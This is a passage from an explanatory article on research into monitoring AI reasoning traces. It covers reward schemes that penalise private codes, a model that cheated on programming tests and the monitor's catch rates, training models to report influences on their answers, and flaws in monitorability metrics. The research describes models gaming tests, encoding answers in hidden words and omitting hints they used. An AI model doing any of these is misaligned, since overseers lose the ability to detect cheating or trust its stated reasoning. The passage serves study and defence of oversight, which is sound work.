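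Suppose one of four bond traces compounds the interest, and the other three divide by 1.08. The price 101.89 has a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after each of the others, so the average is 0.3. The first trace's reward is then ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, before the researchers divide it by the length of the output. If 101.89 were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct, so a trace that leads clearly to the wrong price, 102.03, can get the same reward.

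A model could also game this reward with a private code, for example by writing "blue" whenever it is about to answer 101.89. A penalty discourages this by limiting how much the model can change which outputs follow a given trace. "Blue" did not lead to 101.89 before this training, so giving it that meaning incurs the penalty. The reward focuses on the least informative 75% of traces, because a monitor is most likely to fail on those.

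On the GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned to be brief, this training recovered 56.3% of the lost rating on GPQA, raising the rating from 3.48 to about 3.66. The model kept 80.2% of its token savings. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the training recovered only 23.6% of the lost rating. Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, stayed the same or improved.

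The results for the model that cheated on programming tests show a cost more clearly:

| Training | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. The share of programs that were neither correct nor cheats, presumably because they failed even the visible tests, rose from 2.5% to about 25%. Without the penalty, it rose to nearly 69%. A monitor may miss fewer cheats partly because the model has become worse at passing tests, whether honestly or by cheating.

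The method also helped models that had not been damaged beforehand. In a post with the same title, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses and that outputs agreed more closely with their reasoning traces. The second result is encouraging because it addresses mismatches such as a trace that calculates a ratio of 10 followed by an answer of 100.

### Teaching a model to report influences

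Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, train models to write down what affected their answers. They built pairs of prompts from healthcare, mathematics, law, engineering and everyday situations. One prompt in each pair is plain, and the other adds an influence such as a suggested answer, a new piece of evidence or a reason to deceive. They then trained separate copies of each model in three ways:

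- A copy of the original model receives private guidance to describe how it uses or rejects the influence. The student learns from the resulting traces without seeing the guidance.
- The student writes its own traces, and language models that judge the trace and the answer supply the reward.
- The student writes its own traces, and the guided copy gives feedback on them.

Testing whether this works required dealing with a fault in the usual measure of monitorability, which can overstate how often a monitor catches answers caused by a hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted bond price on 60 of 100 questions with the hint and on 30 without it. The hint must have caused at least 30 of the 60 answers, but nobody can tell which ones. If the monitor flags 42 of the 60, it may have caught all 30, or it may have flagged the 30 answers the model would have given anyway and caught only 12 of the others.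 The true detection rate is somewhere between 40% and 100%, but the usual measure reports 100%.

The upper and lower measures both generally improved after training, but sometimes one rose while the other fell. After the third kind of training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one set of logic questions rose 12.45 points by the upper measure and fell 6.22 points by the lower one. A developer who published only the upper figure could be reporting progress that did not happen.

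The guided traces also share a weakness with traces written with the answer in view. The teacher has been told to look for an influence and the student has not, so the student may learn to write about influences without detecting them. And the second method rewards the trace for satisfying a judge, the kind of pressure Anwar and colleagues set out to avoid. Testing with a monitor not used in training, on influences absent from the training data, would show how serious these problems are.

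### A small model for one field

An 8-billion-parameter model that prices bonds probably differs from GPT-6 Astra in how much it can control its reasoning traces. In OpenAI's March study, larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. Fine-tuning on a strong teacher's traces might increase a student's control, but the developer can easily measure this with OpenAI's published test. The developer could also write instructions for 200 bond questions and compare the model's compliance before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 2% to 8% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

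Traces can be incomplete even when controllability is low. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest controllability score in the March study, at 0.1% according to The Decoder, yet in Anthropic's experiment it left out the hint in 61% of the cases where it used one, which required no skill at concealment. For a credit model, a more useful test would compare applications that differ only in the postcode and check whether the trace mentions the postcode when the decision changes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets and code for measurements of this kind, which a developer could adapt.

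If a language model scores the answers during reinforcement learning, the developer should remove the reasoning trace before the grader sees the text. This takes a few lines of code and prevents the trace from being graded by accident. A developer who uses a process reward model to reward correct steps cannot remove the trace, and should check whether the trained model has learned to raise its score by leaving things out. Before and after training for brevity, the developer should ask the model the same few hundred questions ten times each. A fall in agreement between the runs would reveal the problem that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found.

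There is also a case for letting a small model write more. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's earlier research found that a fairly small model with a long trace could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model needs more computing power per question, which matters to a company with millions of customers but much less to an engineering office that checks fifty designs a week. The office could also ask the model follow-up questions about a doubtful design and give the new reasoning to the reviewer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this improves monitoring without further training.
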